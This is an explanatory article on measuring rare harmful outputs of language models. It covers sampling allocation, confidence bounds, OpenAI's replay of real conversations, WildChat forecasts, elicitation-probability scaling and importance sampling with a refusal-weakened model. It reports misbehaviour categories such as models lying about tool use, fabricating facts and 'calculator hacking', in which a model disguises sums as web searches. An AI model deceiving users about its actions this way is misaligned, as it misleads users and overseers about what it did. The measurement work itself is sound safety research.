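A tester who cares only about the total will also neglect small groups. If a language has 0.01% of traffic and a harmful-output rate of 1%, Neyman's formula allocates it about 4 of the 10,000 prompts. Morikawa and colleagues warn about this and recommend setting a minimum number of prompts for every group and reporting separate results for the groups that matter.

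The formula can also leave a grader's mistakes undetected. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) analyses tests in which people check some of an automatic grader's verdicts. With Neyman's allocation, people never check the verdicts the grader is certain of, so in some cases the test never gathers enough evidence for a decision. Choosing half the checks at random is safer, but it can require nearly twice as many checks as the best design.

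### What a test with no failures shows

If a test with n prompts finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. It works because, if the true rate were 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts would be about 5%.

With proportional sampling, the unusual group gets 200 prompts, and finding no failures among them is still consistent with a failure rate of 1.5%. At that rate, the group would produce 3,000 harmful outputs, more than the 2,000 it actually produces. At the true rate of 1%, there is about a 13% chance of finding no failures in 200 prompts, compared with about 1 in 4,000 for 833 prompts.

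To show with 95% confidence that the unusual group is no riskier than the common one, the tester would need about 6,000 prompts from the unusual group with no failures. This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and that the grader catches every harmful answer. Writing eight questions in 25 wordings each produces 200 prompts, but they are not independent. If the grader misses half of the harmful answers, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles.

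### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids the need to choose weights. Williams and colleagues took random points in recent ChatGPT conversations, kept everything up to the user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate to lying about tool use. After the new model was released, they graded real conversations the same way and compared the results. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

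If 0.3% of the eligible conversations are in Swahili, about 0.3% of the sample will be too, even if nobody has measured that share. Models also rarely identify the simulated conversations as tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled about 5% each of the simulated and real conversations as tests, compared with nearly 100% of traditional test prompts.

The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues changed the simulation after the model's release, but they finalized these forecasts before looking at the real rates.

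| Misbehaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's real rate | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases and all 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

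The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that the rates had not changed since GPT-5.2.

The simulation was closer than that simple assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but did no better overall. The overall score depends heavily on a few common kinds, and the simulation would have scored better than the assumption if fabricated facts, which it badly underestimated, were left out. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate had changed less. Replaying conversations is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the last one, which the developer can't know in advance.

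The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model does sums with its web browser while behaving as if it were searching for something. It was 21 times as common as forecast. Most of this error came from the previously mentioned mismatch with the real product, a mismatch OpenAI should be able to reduce.

The forecast total was more accurate than many of the individual forecasts. For the nine kinds of disallowed content counted earlier, the simulation's forecasts add up to 208 cases per 100,000 replies, about 24% below the actual total of 274. GPT-5.2's total of 225 was slightly closer.

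### What deployment simulation leaves out

The simulation left out attachments, business customers, API programs, temporary chats, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

OpenAI warns that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting for the imbalance, as in stratified sampling.

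Neither the paper nor its seven appendices give results by language, and the sample would be too small for many languages. The forecast for GPT-5.4 relied on about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, so a language that made up 0.1% of them would have about 200. Even if none of those 200 contained a harmful reply, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. That is more than five times GPT-5.4's total rate for the nine kinds of disallowed content.

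OpenAI could solve this by sampling each language separately and weighting each one by its share of traffic. Ten thousand conversations in each of fifty languages would total 500,000, fewer than the roughly 700,000 real conversations it graded to check the GPT-5.4 forecast.

A simulation replays users' messages from conversations with an older model, so users can't react to the new one. If GPT-5.4 refused more requests in English and people responded by switching to another language, the replayed conversations would not show the switch. Traffic also changes for other reasons. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, and Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations.

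### WildChat as a public substitute

OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't access private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

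Outsiders also can't read the models' private reasoning, which the graders used to detect some kinds of misbehaviour, such as fabricating facts. Without it, the average error for those kinds of misbehaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

An error of this size may be acceptable for a rough total, but it is too large for comparing languages. If the estimates for two groups were each off by a factor of 2.44 in opposite directions, a true risk ratio of 3 could appear as low as 0.5 or as high as 18. Errors that affect both groups equally would cancel, but nobody has published a check of how accurate WildChat forecasts are for each language.

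Anyone can search WildChat by language, which is one advantage it has over a random sample of private traffic. A researcher could replay all its Indonesian conversations, for example, and compare the rate of harmful replies with the rate for English. The researcher would still need to know Indonesian's share of the product's traffic to estimate its contribution to total harm.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

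Jones and colleagues try to forecast rare failures using prompts that have not yet caused one. They estimate each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts, p, grows fairly regularly with the number of prompts. Each time that number increases tenfold, −log p shrinks by roughly the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 0.1% and the riskiest of 1,000 has 1%. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 4.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 13%. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts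 in the test rather than relying on two points.

In one experiment, researchers had a Claude model without the usual refusals write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then forecast the highest probability that any prompt would draw a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts with this accuracy are useful for deciding whether a failure is likely at all, but too imprecise for comparing the harm from two languages.

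The method assumes that the test prompts and the real messages come from the same distribution. If the test is entirely in English, the ten riskiest prompts are all English, and the line describes only how risk grows as people send more English prompts.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one English message in a million has an elicitation probability above 50%, compared with one in a thousand in Swahili. If 0.1% of traffic is in Swahili and the rest is in English, 10 million messages will contain about ten such messages in each language. A perfect forecast from English prompts would predict the ten in English and miss the ten in Swahili. If 1% of traffic were in Swahili, the same forecast would miss about 100 of the 110 such messages.

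Adding Swahili at its share of traffic hardly helps, because a test of 1,000 prompts would then contain only one Swahili prompt. The developer would have to collect enough Swahili prompts to fit a separate line, then combine the forecasts using the number of messages in each language.

### Finding rare harmful answers

Estimating an elicitation probability is expensive if the model almost always answers safely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* makes it cheaper with importance sampling. The researchers change the model's activations so that it refuses less often, let this unsafe version write the answers, and correct for the change:

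estimated probability = (sum of real probability / unsafe probability over the harmful answers) / number of answers

The ratio is the original model's probability of writing a given answer divided by the unsafe version's. Suppose the unsafe version writes 500 answers, 200 of them harmful, and the ratio averages 1/2,000 across the harmful ones. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then (200 × 1/2,000) / 500, or 0.02%, which is about one in 5,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that, in its experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers.

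These estimates also varied widely with the wording of the request. The researchers had another model write 25 rewordings of each harmful question without trying to trick the tested model. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% for the riskiest rewording. A tester who uses only one wording or translation of each question could therefore get an estimate that is far off.

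The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on the leading closed models. It may also work less well in low-resource languages, because the direction that controls refusals in English has a weaker effect in some of them. It estimates the risk of a given prompt, so the developer still has to find out how often people send similar prompts.

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well such methods find typical examples of rare behaviour. They sampled a billion answers from a small model, 50 million for each of 20 prompts, so that they knew what the rare answers looked like. The 21 tasks involve simple behaviours such as swearing, with probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. No method was both efficient and accurate. Writing special instructions for the model took little effort but produced answers very different from the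 real rare ones. Training the model on real examples worked better but often took too much effort, because someone has to find the examples first.

All 20 prompts are short English messages from WildChat, so the benchmark doesn't show how well these methods work in other languages or formats. Xun and colleagues also found that less accurate samples led to worse estimates of a behaviour's probability.

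### When the traffic shares are unknown

Testers outside a company usually don't know what share of its traffic each language or input format makes up. They can still publish the harmful-output rate for each one, with the number of prompts and a confidence interval, and calculate the total for a range of plausible shares.

Suppose a tester finds 8 harmful answers among 833 prompts from the unusual group, a rate of about 1%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 1.9%. The table gives the total harmful outputs in 10 million messages, assuming a rate of 0.05% for the common inputs.

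| Traffic share of the unusual group | Total if its rate is 0.4% | Total if its rate is 1% | Total if its rate is 1.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,175 | 5,475 | 5,925 |
| 1% | 5,350 | 5,950 | 6,850 |
| 2% | 5,700 | 6,900 | 8,700 |
| 5% | 6,750 | 9,750 | 14,250 |
| 10% | 8,500 | 14,500 | 23,500 |

If the unusual group makes up 1% of traffic or less, its exact share and rate of harmful outputs don't change the total much. If its share could be as high as 10%, the tester needs better information about both. The rate for common inputs is also uncertain. If the unusual group's share is 2%, five harmful answers among the other 9,167 prompts would be consistent with about 1,700 to 12,500 harmful outputs from common inputs. In that case, adding test prompts for common inputs would improve the estimated total more than a better estimate of the unusual group's share would.

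The tester can choose a plausible range of shares by comparing several public logs and allowing for the large differences between them. If there are more than two groups, the tester can vary one group's share at a time and scale the others in proportion. The report should also include groups without test results, giving each a clearly labelled guess or the widest range that seems reasonable.

The tester can also report the share of traffic at which a group would cause half of all harm, which is 4.8% for a risk ratio of 20. If that ratio is about right, a company that knows only that the group makes up well under 5% of its traffic can conclude that most of its harmful outputs come from common inputs.

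Testers who have only failure rates also need a range for how common harmful requests are, and a separate test of innocent questions.

Publishing a separate rate for each group lets different organizations estimate the total harm from their own use of a model. A bank in Mumbai and a clinic in Nairobi may use the same model with very different mixes of languages, and each can weight the published rates by its own traffic shares.
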